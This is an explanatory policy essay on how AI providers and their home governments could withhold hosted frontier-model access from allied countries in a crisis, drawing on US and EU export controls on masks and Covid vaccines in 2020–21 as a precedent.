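# Would AI providers and home governments withhold model access from allies in a crisis?

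## How access to a hosted AI model can be withheld

Most countries use the strongest AI models as a service. A hospital, bank or ministry sends requests over the internet to computers controlled by a company, usually an American one. In an emergency such as a pandemic, a war or a wave of cyberattacks on the power grid, the hospital needs the model more than usual, and so does everyone else. The company, or the government with legal power over it (its home government), can then cut off the hospital's access. Whether either would do this to a customer in an allied country depends partly on politics and contracts, and partly on the fairly simple mechanics of how access is provided.

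A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and very few companies make them. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) estimate in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the United States and China together control about ninety per cent of the relevant computing power. They think the danger to everyone else is mostly in the future, since most successful break-ins still exploit basic security failings. But exposure is growing, because banks already use AI at scale to detect fraud and large firms are building frontier models into their software development and security work.

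### What the customer holds

A trained model consists of a very long list of numbers, called its weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run the model without its maker. Customers of the leading American companies have only hosted access, which means they use the model over a network while it runs on computers the provider controls. As Rozenshtein points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the weights never leave the provider's servers. If the provider withdraws access, customers keep the answers they have already received but cannot use the model to produce new ones.

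The alternative is an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download and run. No provider can switch off a copy that the hospital already has. Somebody still has to run it, though, and the largest models are far too big for an ordinary hospital server room. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. It is also weaker than the leading American models. In British and American government tests that Woodward and Rogoyski describe, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, while the leading American models, with their safeguards switched off, averaged 28.5.

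Even a country that has a model's weights can run short of inference capacity, the computing power available to answer users' requests rather than train new models. It cannot store this capacity in advance. In *Import Imperatives*, the policy writer Anton Leicht notes that nobody can stockpile AI capability, which leaves buyers dependent on the supply available at the time. Withholding access means refusing, delaying, reducing or ending access that an ally already has or has been promised.

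### Where a request can stop

Each request from the hospital's software includes a key, a secret string that identifies the paying account. According to OpenAI's *Error codes*, a guide for programmers, a revoked key produces error 401, and an account that has reached the usage limit OpenAI assigned to it gets error 429. Retrying does not clear the 429 error; the customer has to ask OpenAI for a higher limit. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require a business to cooperate when Anthropic asks it to verify its identity and its use of the service, and they allow Anthropic to suspend access if it reasonably believes the customer is breaking its rules.

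Providers can also block users by location. OpenAI rejects requests from countries it does not serve with error 403. Its *Supported Countries and Territories* lists the countries where service is allowed, and anyone who uses the service from elsewhere risks losing their account. On paper, OpenAI could drop an ally by deleting its name from the list. Ownership can matter as much as location. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* bars any business that is more than half owned by companies headquartered in places such as China, wherever the business operates, so a manufacturer in Germany has no access if Chinese companies own most of it.

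A provider knows which account sent a request and roughly where it came from, but it seldom knows the user's nationality, which is much harder to check. According to Rozenshtein, this is why Anthropic switched off two of its models for everyone after a June 2026 US order barred foreign nationals from accessing them.

Many organisations buy models through a cloud company rather than directly from the developer. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, for example, sells Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 through its Bedrock service. This adds a point where access can be cut off, without removing the others. Terms that Anthropic (2024) wrote for customers of Google's cloud confined use to the countries Anthropic itself supports. In June 2026 Anthropic asked AWS to revoke Fable 5 and its restricted sibling, Mythos 5, "for all users in all regions", according to Reuters' *AWS- Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke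 Access To Claude Fable 5*. An AWS region is a cluster of data centres in one area, so keeping requests inside Europe would not have protected customers.

Access can be cut at the data centre that houses the chips. Its owner can disconnect it, and the local government can cut its electricity. A data centre can also run out of capacity. OpenAI's servers, for example, return error 503 when too many requests arrive at once. Having a data centre on its own soil gives an ally some power over the machines, but the developer still controls the software that runs on them. Developers also depend on suppliers, and Anthropic's terms let it suspend customers when one of its suppliers cuts Anthropic off.

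Finally, the request names a particular model, and a provider can remove one model while leaving the rest. AWS told customers in its June notice that Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, still worked. IsDown, a site that tracks outages, classified the event as "minor" in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Losing a model might be more serious for a hospital that had tested and approved its software with only that model.

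### Who decides

A provider can withhold access on its own. OpenAI put a usage ceiling on a particular account without being ordered to, and Anthropic's standard terms allow it to end a contract on thirty days' notice even if the customer has not breached it.

A home government can also order the provider to stop providing access. The usual instrument is an export control, which forbids sending a good, technology or service abroad, or to foreign nationals, without a government licence. The provider has to comply even if it disagrees. In June, Anthropic carried out an order while disputing the reasons for it in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

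A provider may also withhold access because the government asks it to, without ordering it. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, gives several reasons why a company would agree. Contracts with the US security establishment are lucrative. It may also be an advantage to be one of its trusted partners (organisations approved to use a model that the public, or foreigners, cannot use). A company already in a dispute with Washington has little leverage to refuse, and it knows that an order can follow a request.

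An ally that has lost access may not be able to tell whether the provider acted alone, obeyed a binding order or agreed to a government request, and its remedies differ in each case. If the provider acted alone, the ally can turn to the provider's competitors or rely on its contract, which may offer little protection. A binding order gives the provider a good excuse, so the ally has to take the matter up with the government that issued it. If the government only made a request, the ally has a stronger claim against the provider on paper, because no law compelled the company to stop. In practice, though, there may be no document to challenge, the government can say that the company made its own choice, and the company can hint that it was forced to comply.

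### How much access an ally can lose

The mildest form of withholding is late release. Leicht, in *Cut Off*, expects future models to go first to US security agencies, then to trusted defenders (American firms and perhaps a few foreign ones), then to companies that pass strict vetting, and to everyone else some months later. An ally in the last group keeps its existing access but is always behind. The delay hardly matters to a hospital's billing office, but it may matter a great deal to a ministry whose attackers have the newer model. Late release is also the hardest form of withholding to call a breach, unless someone had promised the ally the new model by a certain date.

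An ally may instead get the model on time but in a weaker version. According to AWS, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, except that Fable has safety classifiers, which are filters that block requests on dangerous subjects. Only a small group of customers can use Mythos, the version without them. Anthropic acknowledges that many legitimate users have complained that the filters block too much. The company has so far restricted access this way by customer, but a government could have it do so by country.

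An ally whose capacity is cut still has the right model but gets fewer answers from it. OpenAI sells guaranteed capacity through Scale Tier, while pay-as-you-go customers share a pool and may get slower responses when demand is high. Leicht compares exporters who restrict the supply of AI to OPEC, the oil producers' cartel, and warns that they can always claim a shortage that no contract covers. A hospital using the model may see the same error message whether the restriction is deliberate or the service is just busy.

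A full cut-off blocks every request. Leicht calls it the nuclear option because it would wreck the exporting country's credibility and the exporting companies' business for a long time. That risk is a real deterrent, though the US government still ordered a cut-off of two models in June 2026. It is probably a much weaker deterrent against the three quieter measures, which an exporter can explain away.

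### Scarcity and security

One reason to withhold a model from an ally is a shortage of computing capacity. Ordinary software hardly has this problem, since another copy costs its maker almost nothing, but each answer from a frontier model occupies chips that could be serving someone else. Leicht argues in *Cut Off* that falling computing costs will not fix this, because they make last year's capabilities cheap while the newest ones keep getting more expensive to run. When chips run short, the provider serves whoever pays most, or whoever its government wants served first. Members of Congress have already considered giving Americans first refusal on American chips, and Leicht can imagine the same rule for the output of American models.

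The other motive is security. The government does not want foreigners to have the model, even if there are spare chips to run it. It may fear that someone will use the model for cyberattacks or to design a biological weapon, or that spies will steal the weights from a poorly guarded data centre abroad. It may also fear distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a better model's answers. The Strategist's *After Mythos, Australia should prepare to battle for access to frontier AI* adds another reason. Every developed country has people who break into foreign computers, and a model that finds software flaws is more useful to them if other countries cannot use it to fix their own software.

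More chips would relieve scarcity, but a security objection can be resolved only by better safeguards, stricter vetting of users or a change of mind in the home government. Leicht's main proposal is that allies offer American companies cheap energy for data centres in return for guaranteed access, so that a company that breaks its promise loses the power supply to an expensive data centre. This looks like a sensible bargain when the problem is scarcity. It is weaker against a security order because it relies on angry American companies lobbying their own government, which could easily take longer than the emergency lasts. Allies do have other leverage. GMF's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* notes that Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea all play crucial roles in making advanced chips. But a threat to slow next year's chip production would do little to help a hospital that needs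 access to a model immediately.

Governments often have both security and scarcity motives for withholding access. In spring 2026 the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend Mythos to 70 companies. According to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, officials worried about misuse and also feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve 120 organisations without degrading the government's own use of the model. Anthropic told Axios that computing power was "not a constraint" (*Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026). Outsiders could not tell which worry weighed more. A government may also withhold access to win a concession on trade or something else, and Leicht expects Washington to try this sooner or later. A government that did so would have good reason to cite scarcity or security instead.

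### Why people compare AI with Covid vaccines

Governments faced much the same problem with vaccines in 2020 and 2021, when a small number of companies made them and everybody needed them at once. Richer countries had signed advance purchase agreements, which are contracts to pay for goods before anyone has made or approved them, but the governments of the countries where the factories stood could hold doses back whatever those contracts promised. AI also has few producers, the need in an emergency would be as sudden, governments are again signing agreements ahead of time, and a home government can again override them. The vaccine case is useful because it left a record of disputes, such as the European Union's lawsuit against AstraZeneca over late deliveries, that tested particular promises under real pressure. Few AI agreements have yet been through anything similar.

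What governments did is usually called vaccine nationalism. Fortune (2021) defined it as the monopolisation of vaccines by wealthy nations, and reported a Northeastern University study which found that it could cause almost twice as many deaths as sharing the doses. The term covers both buying up supply in advance and stopping exports from factories on one's own soil. Any rich country can buy up supply, but only a producing country can stop exports. Export bans are the greater worry for countries that import AI, because they have money to spend but no frontier developer at home. A government can do either without any ill will towards allies, because ministers answer to their own voters.

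Woodward and Rogoyski see a close parallel in satellite navigation, where the United States kept the ability to deny its GPS signal in a crisis and Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. The Strategist compares model access to fighter aircraft, since Washington sells Australia the F-35 but has never sold it the F-22. Scarcity plays no part in the GPS case, because an additional receiver does not reduce the signal available to others, and it was not why the United States withheld the F-22. Governments withheld vaccines, by contrast, almost entirely because they had too few doses, and hardly anyone thought that vaccinating people in allied countries posed a security risk.

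## The United States: masks and vaccines under the Defense Production Act

In April 2020 the United States tried to stop exports of masks, and from December 2020 until spring 2021 almost none of its vaccine doses went abroad. Its main legal tool in both cases was the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War and later extended to emergencies other than war. The Act covers services as well as goods, so a president could try to use it on AI computing. Some of its powers expire unless Congress renews them, and the renewal in force during the pandemic lasted until 30 September 2025.

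### How the Act moves a buyer up the queue

A filter factory might have orders waiting from a German drug company, an American brewery and a contractor working for the US government. Ordinarily, it fills them in the agreed sequence. If the contractor's order carries a priority rating, the factory has to accept it, within limits, and fill it before the other two, even if they were placed months earlier.

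*Covid-19 vaccine supply chains and the Defense Production Act* (Bown 2022) describes two grades of rating. A DO order goes ahead of unrated orders, and a DX order goes ahead of both DO and unrated orders. DX ratings need Cabinet-level approval and are rare; in 2018 only 13 defence programmes had one, including the Minuteman missile and Air Force One. DO ratings are routine. The Defense Department places about 300,000 rated orders a year, although most vaccine companies knew little about them before 2020. The Covid vaccine contracts carried DO ratings.

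A company with a rated order must use the rating when it buys from its own suppliers, and they must do the same with theirs. A vaccine maker can therefore get filters ahead of a foreign customer, even though the government never ordered filters. The company may not use the rating to buy more than the order requires or to get supplies sooner than necessary, and it needs separate permission to use the rating for production equipment. Suppliers cannot charge more for a rated order. Bown, a trade economist, suspects that this rule worsened shortages by giving suppliers less reason to build new capacity.

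A supplier of health goods has to accept rated orders only up to the quantity it sold in the previous two years. It must turn down a rated order if equal or higher-rated orders already prevent it from delivering on time. A supplier that refuses without such grounds can face fines and jail.

When a priority order delays another customer's delivery, the Act protects the supplier from damages for anything "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with the order. In December 2020 Catalent, a contractor that puts drugs into vials, dropped an agreement to bottle Tepezza, a drug for thyroid eye disease, because a vaccine maker had passed its priority rating on to Catalent. Nobody knows how many other contracts companies broke for this reason. A foreign customer would have little hope of winning damages in an American court. A court elsewhere might not accept an American statute as an excuse,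 but the emergency would probably be over by the time it ruled.

The Act also contains an allocation power, which, unlike a priority rating, does not depend on a purchase. According to *Prioritization and Allocation of Certain Scarce or Threatened Health and Medical Resources* (2020), the Federal Emergency Management Agency's (FEMA's) rule for masks, the president can allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. He can use this power to keep goods in the country. Before using it to control the civilian market, he must find that the material is scarce and critical, and that the government cannot otherwise meet defence needs without seriously disrupting normal supply. President Trump made that finding for protective equipment and ventilators in March 2020.

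### Masks, April 2020

On 2 April 2020 Trump invoked the Act against the Minnesota-based manufacturer 3M. The White House's *Order Under the Defense Production Act Regarding 3M Company* directed FEMA to acquire as many of 3M's N95 respirators as the agency's head thought appropriate. N95s are close-fitting masks that filter out fine particles, and American hospitals were short of them. The order does not mention exports, but according to 3M (2020), the administration separately asked the company to stop sending American-made respirators to Canada and Latin America.

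3M publicly objected on 3 April. It accepted the order to serve FEMA first, but said it was a critical supplier to health workers in the countries the administration wanted to cut off. It also warned that other governments would probably retaliate, as some already had, and that the United States would then have fewer masks. Retaliation was a practical concern because 3M had just obtained China's approval to ship 10 million respirators from its Chinese factories to the United States.

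Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, replied the same day. Radio Canada International's *Trudeau warns the U.S. not to block imports of medical equipment* (2020) reported that he called reducing trade in medical goods "a mistake" and mentioned the thousands of Canadian nurses who crossed from Windsor every day to work in Detroit. A day later he ruled out retaliation, but reminded Washington of supplies that Canada could withhold, noting that it sent the United States gloves, test kits and materials for the N95 masks themselves (Jamaica Gleaner, 2020).

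The dispute ended on 6 April, when 3M agreed to import 166.5 million respirators over three months, mainly from China, and to keep supplying Canada and Latin America from its US plants. Trump said, "So the 3M saga ends very happily," according to The Nation Thailand's *3M will import masks from China for U.S. to resolve dispute*.

The volumes explain much of his happiness with the deal. The imports came to about 55 million respirators a month, while 3M's American plants made 35 million and exported only a "small proportion" of them, so stopping exports would have provided fewer masks than the deal did. 3M was making 1.1 billion respirators a year worldwide, which leaves roughly 57 million a month from plants outside the United States. The plan would have taken nearly all of these until new capacity opened. Canada kept its supply, and 3M's customers in Asia presumably waited longer for theirs.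 Bown says the administration used the Act to compel the shipments, while 3M's account is more cordial.

The administration had meanwhile decided to control exports of protective equipment more generally, and on 7 April FEMA put a rule into effect using the allocation power. It covered N95s and other filtering respirators, reusable respirators and their cartridges, surgical masks, and medical gloves. Customs officers had to hold shipments at the border while FEMA decided whether to release them, return them for American use, or buy them with a rated order. FEMA would weigh six factors, including American need, humanitarian concerns, and relations with other countries. Breaking the rule was punishable by up to a year in prison, and smuggling the goods out by up to ten.

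The rule exempted American manufacturers that had supplied foreign customers continuously since at least 1 January 2020, provided that over the past year they had distributed within the United States at least 80 per cent of the item they produced there. FEMA may well have had 3M in mind. The exemption protected established customers but not those who had started buying from America because of the pandemic.

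On 17 April FEMA added ten more exemptions, including ones for charitable donations, diplomatic shipments and goods passing through the country. The ninth exempted all shipments to Canada and Mexico, as long as the exporter certified that the goods would stay there. FEMA argued, much as Trudeau had, that American supply chains would suffer if Canadian and Mexican workers in food, energy or car manufacturing lacked protective equipment, and that restrictions would harm diplomatic ties. Allies in Europe and Asia got no such blanket exemption. FEMA could withdraw any exemption at any time.

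The Congressional Research Service briefing *Export Restrictions in Response to the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that supporters said the rule was not an outright ban, because FEMA could release whatever the United States did not need. Critics replied that the country imported far more of these goods than it exported, and so had more to lose if other countries imposed similar rules. FEMA kept a version of the rule in force until it expired on 30 June 2021, according to the agency's *Information Update about the Export Allocation Rule on Medical Supplies and Equipment* (2021).

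3M's objection probably made the administration reconsider its request, and the Chinese masks made it easy to give way. Fear of retaliation may also have contributed, though Canada had explicitly ruled out retaliating. Canada's argument about mutual dependence seems to have had more influence on the exemption of 17 April, in which FEMA repeated much of it.

### Vaccines, 2020 and 2021

Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and manufacture Covid vaccines, ordered at least 100 million doses from each of six companies before anyone knew whose vaccine would work. Five of the contracts carried priority ratings. Pfizer, a large American company, refused a rating in July 2020. It then had trouble getting inputs, perhaps because suppliers had to fill the other five companies' orders first, and its chief executive asked the government for help. Pfizer's second contract, in December,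 included a rating.

Under a rated contract, a company's American plants had to fill the government's order before anyone else's. *The Real Vaccine Procurement Problem* (Bollyky and Bown, 2021) reports that manufacturers had to allocate hundreds of millions of doses to the US government before shipping any abroad, and that this policy continued into the first three months of the Biden administration. The government could also enlarge its orders, so foreign customers could not know how long they would wait for American-made Moderna doses. Moderna's contract was for 100 million doses with an option on 400 million more, and the government took another 100 million in December and 100 million again in February.

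Companies could not use their ratings to help foreign customers either. Gregory Gillette, Operation Warp Speed's senior counsel, said in December 2020 that his office had to make sure companies used the Act only for US government orders.

Trump set out the general policy on 8 December 2020 in Executive Order 13962, *Ensuring Access to United States Government COVID-19 Vaccines*. Americans were to have priority access to vaccines that the government had bought or that companies had developed in the United States. Once the health secretary determined that there was enough for every American who wanted a dose, officials were to help "allies, partners, and others" get access. The order set no date or number of doses for this help, gave nobody a right they could enforce in court, and did not ban exports.

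In April 2021 a Biden administration official could therefore truthfully say that the United States had imposed no "outright bans" on exporting vaccines or their ingredients, as The Hindu's *Biden administration denies ‘outright ban’ on vaccine raw materials* reported. The lack of an outright ban made very little difference to countries waiting for doses. By the end of February, American plants had supplied the government with 103 million doses from Pfizer and Moderna. Canada, a few hours' drive from Pfizer's Michigan plant, was getting its Pfizer doses from Belgium, which left it exposed to the European Union's new export licensing. Launch and Scale Speedometer's *Taking a closer look at vaccine exports* found that most vaccine exports before the G7 summit in June came from the EU, China, India and Russia.

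The first notable exception came on 18 March 2021, when the White House announced that it would lend 2.5 million AstraZeneca doses to Mexico and 1.5 million to Canada, to be repaid in doses later. American regulators had still not authorised the AstraZeneca vaccine by the end of 2021, so nobody in the United States could have received these doses in the ordinary vaccination campaign. Bown puts the whole American supply of AstraZeneca vaccine that year at 4 million doses, the same as the two loands combined. Roughly 105 million more reportedly went to waste because of contamination problems at the Emergent BioSolutions plant that made them or because they expired.

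Regular commercial exports began a few weeks later. Pfizer started sending doses from Michigan to Mexico at the end of April and to Canada in early May, about four and a half months after American regulators had authorised its vaccine. By then the domestic shortage was easing. Biden had announced on 11 March that every American adult would be eligible for vaccination by 1 May, and by the end of June Pfizer and Moderna had supplied the country with more than 360 million doses. In July the government ordered 500 million Pfizer doses to donate abroad. In November it gave the African Union its place in Moderna's delivery queue, saying it had plenty of doses. American plants made about a billion doses in 2021, and more than half went to other countries.

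The government changed course on vaccines mainly because Americans had enough. Canada's arguments about nurses and shared supply chains were as good in January 2021 as they had been the previous April, but Canada still had to wait. In the mask dispute, 3M could offer the administration a large new supply from China in return for being allowed to keep exporting to Canada. No vaccine company had a comparable stock of authorised doses to offer, and Canada was not making Covid vaccines that the United States needed. The loans show that diplomacy could secure supplies from Washington early, provided Americans were not using them.

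### The dispute over vaccine ingredients

Vaccine-producing countries also depended on one another for supplies, and Bown (2023) points out that their factories could not make doses without imported inputs. Many of the specialised filters, pumps and disposable bags came from American plants, and a vaccine maker's priority rating extended to its orders for these. In early February 2021 the Biden administration announced that it had used the Act to get Pfizer more pumps and filters. The administration meant this as good news for Americans, but foreign manufacturers took it as an explanation for their own shortages.

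Adar Poonawalla, head of the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker, asked Biden on 16 April to "lift the embargo" on raw materials. The heads of CureVac in Germany and Biological E in India made similar complaints, and in May French president Emmanuel Macron called on the United States to end export bans on vaccines and their ingredients. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) reported a more careful version of the Indian manufacturers' case, that American companies were filling the suppliers' queues with orders for the US market.

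There was no embargo, and Bollyky and Bown report that supply-chain data later confirmed this. Import records show that both the Serum Institute and Biological E received considerably more from American suppliers in the six months to March 2021 than in the previous six. The cut reported in Panjiva's *Serum Institute pleads for COVID-19 supplies as U.S. slashes API shipments* was to active pharmaceutical ingredients (APIs), which are different from the bags and filters at the centre of the dispute.

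Bollyky and Bown also doubt that the Act caused much of the shortage. The world suddenly needed ten billion doses, and suppliers could not have kept up whatever the US government did. ABEC, which made bioreactor bags for the Serum Institute, quoted 16 weeks for new orders, and its customers reported waits of 10 to 12 months across the industry. In Germany, where the Act does not apply, the contractor IDT Biologika postponed work on a dengue vaccine to make room for Covid vaccines. Poonawalla himself later said he had not expanded the Serum Institute's capacity sooner because he had no orders to justify it.

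This evidence refutes the claim that the United States embargoed supplies, but not the complaint that its priority ratings pushed foreign buyers back in the queue. The Serum Institute could have received more bags than before and still fewer than it would have without the ratings. Bollyky and Bown accept that giving some companies priority must have hurt others, but think those others were probably making less urgent drugs and vaccines. They cannot determine how much foreign Covid vaccine makers lost, because neither administration published the exact terms of its priority contracts. They argue that this secrecy caused much of the diplomatic damage, since any manufacturer behind on its deliveries could blame Washington and nobody could check. It may also have encouraged companies to hoard supplies in case a rated order arrived.

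American officials handled the complaints badly at first. On 22 April, during a severe Covid wave in India, a State Department spokesperson defended the supposed restrictions as part of a successful effort to vaccinate Americans. According to Bollyky and Bown, the White House changed its approach only after a public outcry and after China began publicising its own medical shipments to India. Tim Manning, who coordinated Covid supplies for the White House, then explained that a priority rating was not an export ban. The administration also sent the Serum Institute filters that an American producer of the AstraZeneca vaccine had presumably obtained with a priority rating, and it helped CureVac get inputs in May.

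In early June the Biden administration removed the priority ratings from the AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi-GSK contracts. Bown thinks foreign complaints contributed to this decision. The United States gave up little by doing this, because its regulators had not authorised any of the three vaccines. It kept the ratings for Pfizer, Moderna and Johnson & Johnson, whose vaccines Americans were getting.

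## The European Union: export controls on masks and vaccines

The European Commission, the EU's executive, introduced export licences for protective equipment in 2020 and for vaccines in 2021. The licences applied at the border of the EU's single market, within which goods are supposed to move freely between member countries. The Commission introduced the 2020 licences partly to stop EU members withholding masks from one another. The EU controlled that border, but it had no law like the Defense Production Act to put its own orders ahead of a factory's other orders, and its member governments ran their own health policy.

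### Masks, March 2020

On 26 February 2020 Italy asked the other members for masks through the EU's civil protection system, which passes on governments' requests for emergency help. No member offered any. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Crisis at the commission* (2020) reports that members had donated 56 tonnes of protective equipment to China that month, and that the last flight had left Vienna three days before Italy's request. The Taipei Times (2020) reported that Janez Lenarčič, the commissioner for crisis management, blamed "a lack of equipment" more than a lack of solidarity. France's stock had indeed fallen from 1.7 billion masks in 2011 to 117 million by 2020, and Belgium had ordered the destruction of 38 million in 2017 and never replaced them. But France still had many masks, and governments that had some were no longer willing to give them away.

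Within a week they were also stopping private sales. President Macron announced on 3 March that France would requisition all masks. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2020), the decree covered FFP2 respirators (roughly the European equivalent of N95s) held by any organisation, surgical masks held by manufacturers and distributors, and FFP2s produced up to 31 May. Companies could not export requisitioned masks. On 4 March Germany banned exports of masks, gloves and other protective gear. Reed Smith's *The EU's response to COVID-19* (2020) notes that the German ban applied to exports to EU and non-EU countries alike, and allowed licences only in narrow cases such as concerted international aid.

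The German health minister, Jens Spahn, asked his colleagues to understand that the countries taking these measures had bigger outbreaks that had started earlier. Medical Xpress (2020) reported that a Commission spokesman would not say whether the measures were legal under single-market rules. Fifteen members, more than half, eventually restricted the movement of medical equipment or drugs within the EU, even though they shared a market, a court and a body of law requiring free trade among them. Border officials stopped trucks carrying masks and gowns. One government restricted exports of 1,324 products, including paracetamol, according to the European Court of Auditors.

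The Commission could address one of the arguments that governments made for their bans. In Lenarčič's paraphrase, they said there were "people running around Europe with big bags of cash" buying everything at any price. If Germany allowed masks to be exported to Italy, a trader there could resell them to a richer buyer outside the EU, and neither country would have them. Requiring a licence to export masks from the EU would prevent this.

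The Commission introduced export controls on 15 March 2020 with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2020/402* (2020). Companies needed a licence from their national government to send masks, visors, goggles, gloves or protective clothing out of the EU. The government had five working days to decide, or ten in exceptional cases, and had to consider whether the shipment served purposes such as international aid. The Commission justified the rule on the grounds that only the Czech Republic, France, Germany and Poland made much of this equipment, and that some of the EU's usual foreign suppliers were restricting their own exports. The same day, the internal market commissioner, Thierry Breton, said that Berlin and Paris had agreed after "intense discussions" to allow exports, particularly to Italy (Wake, *EU limits medical equipment exports in virus fight*, 2020). Britain had left the EU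 in January but was still in a transition period, so the rule treated it as part of the EU.

This account simplifies how the internal bans ended. Germany replaced its first order with a new one on 12 March, and Allen & Overy, another law firm, expected both countries to revise their rules in response to the EU's action. But Global Trade Alert's *France*, an entry in a database of trade measures, dates the end of the French requisition to 31 May. The Commission's own scheme was shorter. It ran for six weeks, and a revised version requiring governments to consult the Commission before granting a licence ended a month later, on 25 May.

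Under the revised version, companies made more than 1,300 requests and governments approved 95 per cent of them. Despite the high approval rate, only about 13 million masks left the EU in that month. By some estimates, Europe needed 10 million a day in April. Either few companies had masks to spare, or companies that expected a refusal did not apply.

### Licences for vaccines

The Commission bought Covid vaccines for all member countries. According to the European Court of Auditors' *EU COVID-19 vaccine procurement* (2022), none of the Commission's eight advance purchase agreements explicitly gave the EU priority if demand exceeded supply. Britain had obtained priority clauses in four of its five agreements. AstraZeneca warned the Commission in December 2020 that it would miss its delivery target, and in the first quarter of 2021 it supplied 30 million of the 120 million doses due. The Commission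 later sued, but in January 2021 it wanted a faster remedy.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/111* (2021) took effect on 30 January and required a licence to export Covid vaccines or their active substances. In practice it applied only to companies that had advance purchase agreements with the EU, including AstraZeneca, Pfizer and Moderna. The manufacturer applied to the government of the country where it had made the vaccine, which had two working days to draft a decision, or four in exceptional cases. If the Commission disagreed, it had one working day to issue an opinion, which the government had to follow. The government could grant a licence only if the volume of exports did not threaten deliveries under the EU's contracts.

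The Commission exempted many of the EU's neighbours, including Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the western Balkan countries, along with Israel and much of North Africa. It also exempted humanitarian shipments, donated doses, and exports to the 92 poorer countries eligible for subsidised doses from COVAX, the international vaccine-sharing programme. Suppliers still needed permission to export to other countries, including Britain, the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia. The Commission was concerned that doses were going to "non-vulnerable countries", a category that includes most of the EU's rich allies.

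### Article 16

The Commission's draft also dealt with a gap in the EU's border. Under the Northern Ireland Protocol, part of the Brexit settlement, Northern Ireland stayed in the EU's single market for goods to avoid border checks with the Republic of Ireland. A company could therefore have sent vaccines from Belgium to Belfast without an export licence, and from there to the rest of the United Kingdom.

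To close this route, the draft invoked Article 16, an emergency clause for serious "economic, societal or environmental difficulties", as The Medicine Maker explains. This would have put controls on vaccines at the border the Protocol was meant to keep open. The Commission published the plan on 29 January and dropped it within hours. The *Commission statement on the vaccine export authorisation scheme* promised to leave the Protocol unaffected and said that the Commission was "not triggering the safeguard clause". The Commission also warned that it would consider "all the instruments at its disposal" if companies got round the licences by other routes. The final regulation still required exporters to report how many doses they had distributed in Northern Ireland.

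The episode seems to have been more a blunder than a considered threat. SupplyChainBrain's *Faced With a Vaccine Emergency, the EU Made an Enemy of Everyone* (2021) reports that the commissioners, who normally decide collectively, were deeply divided over compulsory licences. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and her personal staff chose the tougher option and rushed to meet their own Friday deadline. They had invited reporters to a technical briefing before the proposal was final. This is some evidence that a government under pressure may announce restrictions before working out what they mean for its allies.

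### The shipment to Australia

By 10 February EU governments had approved all 37 export requests they had received, according to Reuters. The only refusal came in early March, when Italy stopped AstraZeneca from sending 250,700 doses to Australia. Pharmaceutical Technology reported that the Italian foreign ministry gave three reasons: Australia was not "vulnerable", AstraZeneca's vaccine was scarce in Europe, and the shipment was large compared with what the company had so far supplied to Italy and the EU. The Commission could have overruled Italy but did not.

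The dispute was with AstraZeneca, and Australia was probably not the target. By 24 March EU governments had licensed about a million doses for export to Australia, four times as many as Italy had refused, according to a European Commission list of destinations. Australia had done nothing to Italy. It lost a shipment because its supplier, AstraZeneca, bottled the doses in Italy and was failing to deliver to Italy.

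### Reciprocity and proportionality

On 24 March the Commission widened the grounds for refusal. Until then, a company that was meeting its EU contracts was unlikely to be refused. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/521* (2021) required governments to consider the receiving country as well. Under the reciprocity test, they had to consider whether that country restricted its own exports of vaccines or raw materials to the EU, "either by law or by any other means", including through contracts with manufacturers. Under the proportionality test, they had to consider how bad its epidemic was, how many of its people had been vaccinated and how much vaccine it already had.

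The mention of contracts was aimed at Britain. The legal journal Verfassungsblog (2021) points out that a country has no need to ban exports if it has in effect bought everything its factories can make. The same phrase would cover the American priority contracts. Both countries were also well ahead of the EU in vaccinating people.

The Commission also suspended most of the exemptions for neighbouring countries, because it suspected that companies were sending doses through them to avoid the licences. Exports to Norway, Switzerland and Israel now needed licences too, although Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein got their exemption back in May. The 92 poorer countries kept their exemptions. Even Pfizer, which was in good standing with the EU, could lose an export licence because of the destination country's actions. One defender of the change told Fortune (2021) that it would give the EU "a certain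 leverage" in talks with other big vaccine producers.

### One refusal in 2,700 requests

The Commission initially planned to run the scheme until the end of March 2021 but extended it to 31 December. EEAS's *EU continues to play leading role in delivering vaccines to the world* (2021), a release from the EU's diplomatic service, reports that by 12 October governments had approved more than 2,700 export requests, covering 832 million doses for 57 destinations, and rejected one. That rejection, by Italy, blocked a number of doses equal to about 0.03 per cent of those approved. In 2022 the auditors still knew of only one blocked shipment.

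Approved doses were not necessarily shipped, since delivery was up to the manufacturer. The European Commission's *EU replaces COVID-19 vaccines export authorisation mechanism with new monitoring tool* (2021), which announced in November that the scheme would lapse, gives the best total for actual exports. By then the EU had exported more than 1.3 billion doses, over half of what it had produced. This total is higher than the approved total partly because it runs to a later date, and presumably also because it includes exports that needed no licence.

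On these figures, the scheme looks like a threat that the Commission almost never carried out. The auditors describe blocking exports as a last resort. Tightening the rules did not visibly slow exports. Governments had approved the export of about 43 million doses by 24 March, nearly eight weeks into the scheme, and 148 million by 27 April, according to EEAS's *EU continues to actively support vaccine production and global distribution*. Some of that increase reflects growing production, and some may reflect exports to neighbouring countries that had just come under the scheme.

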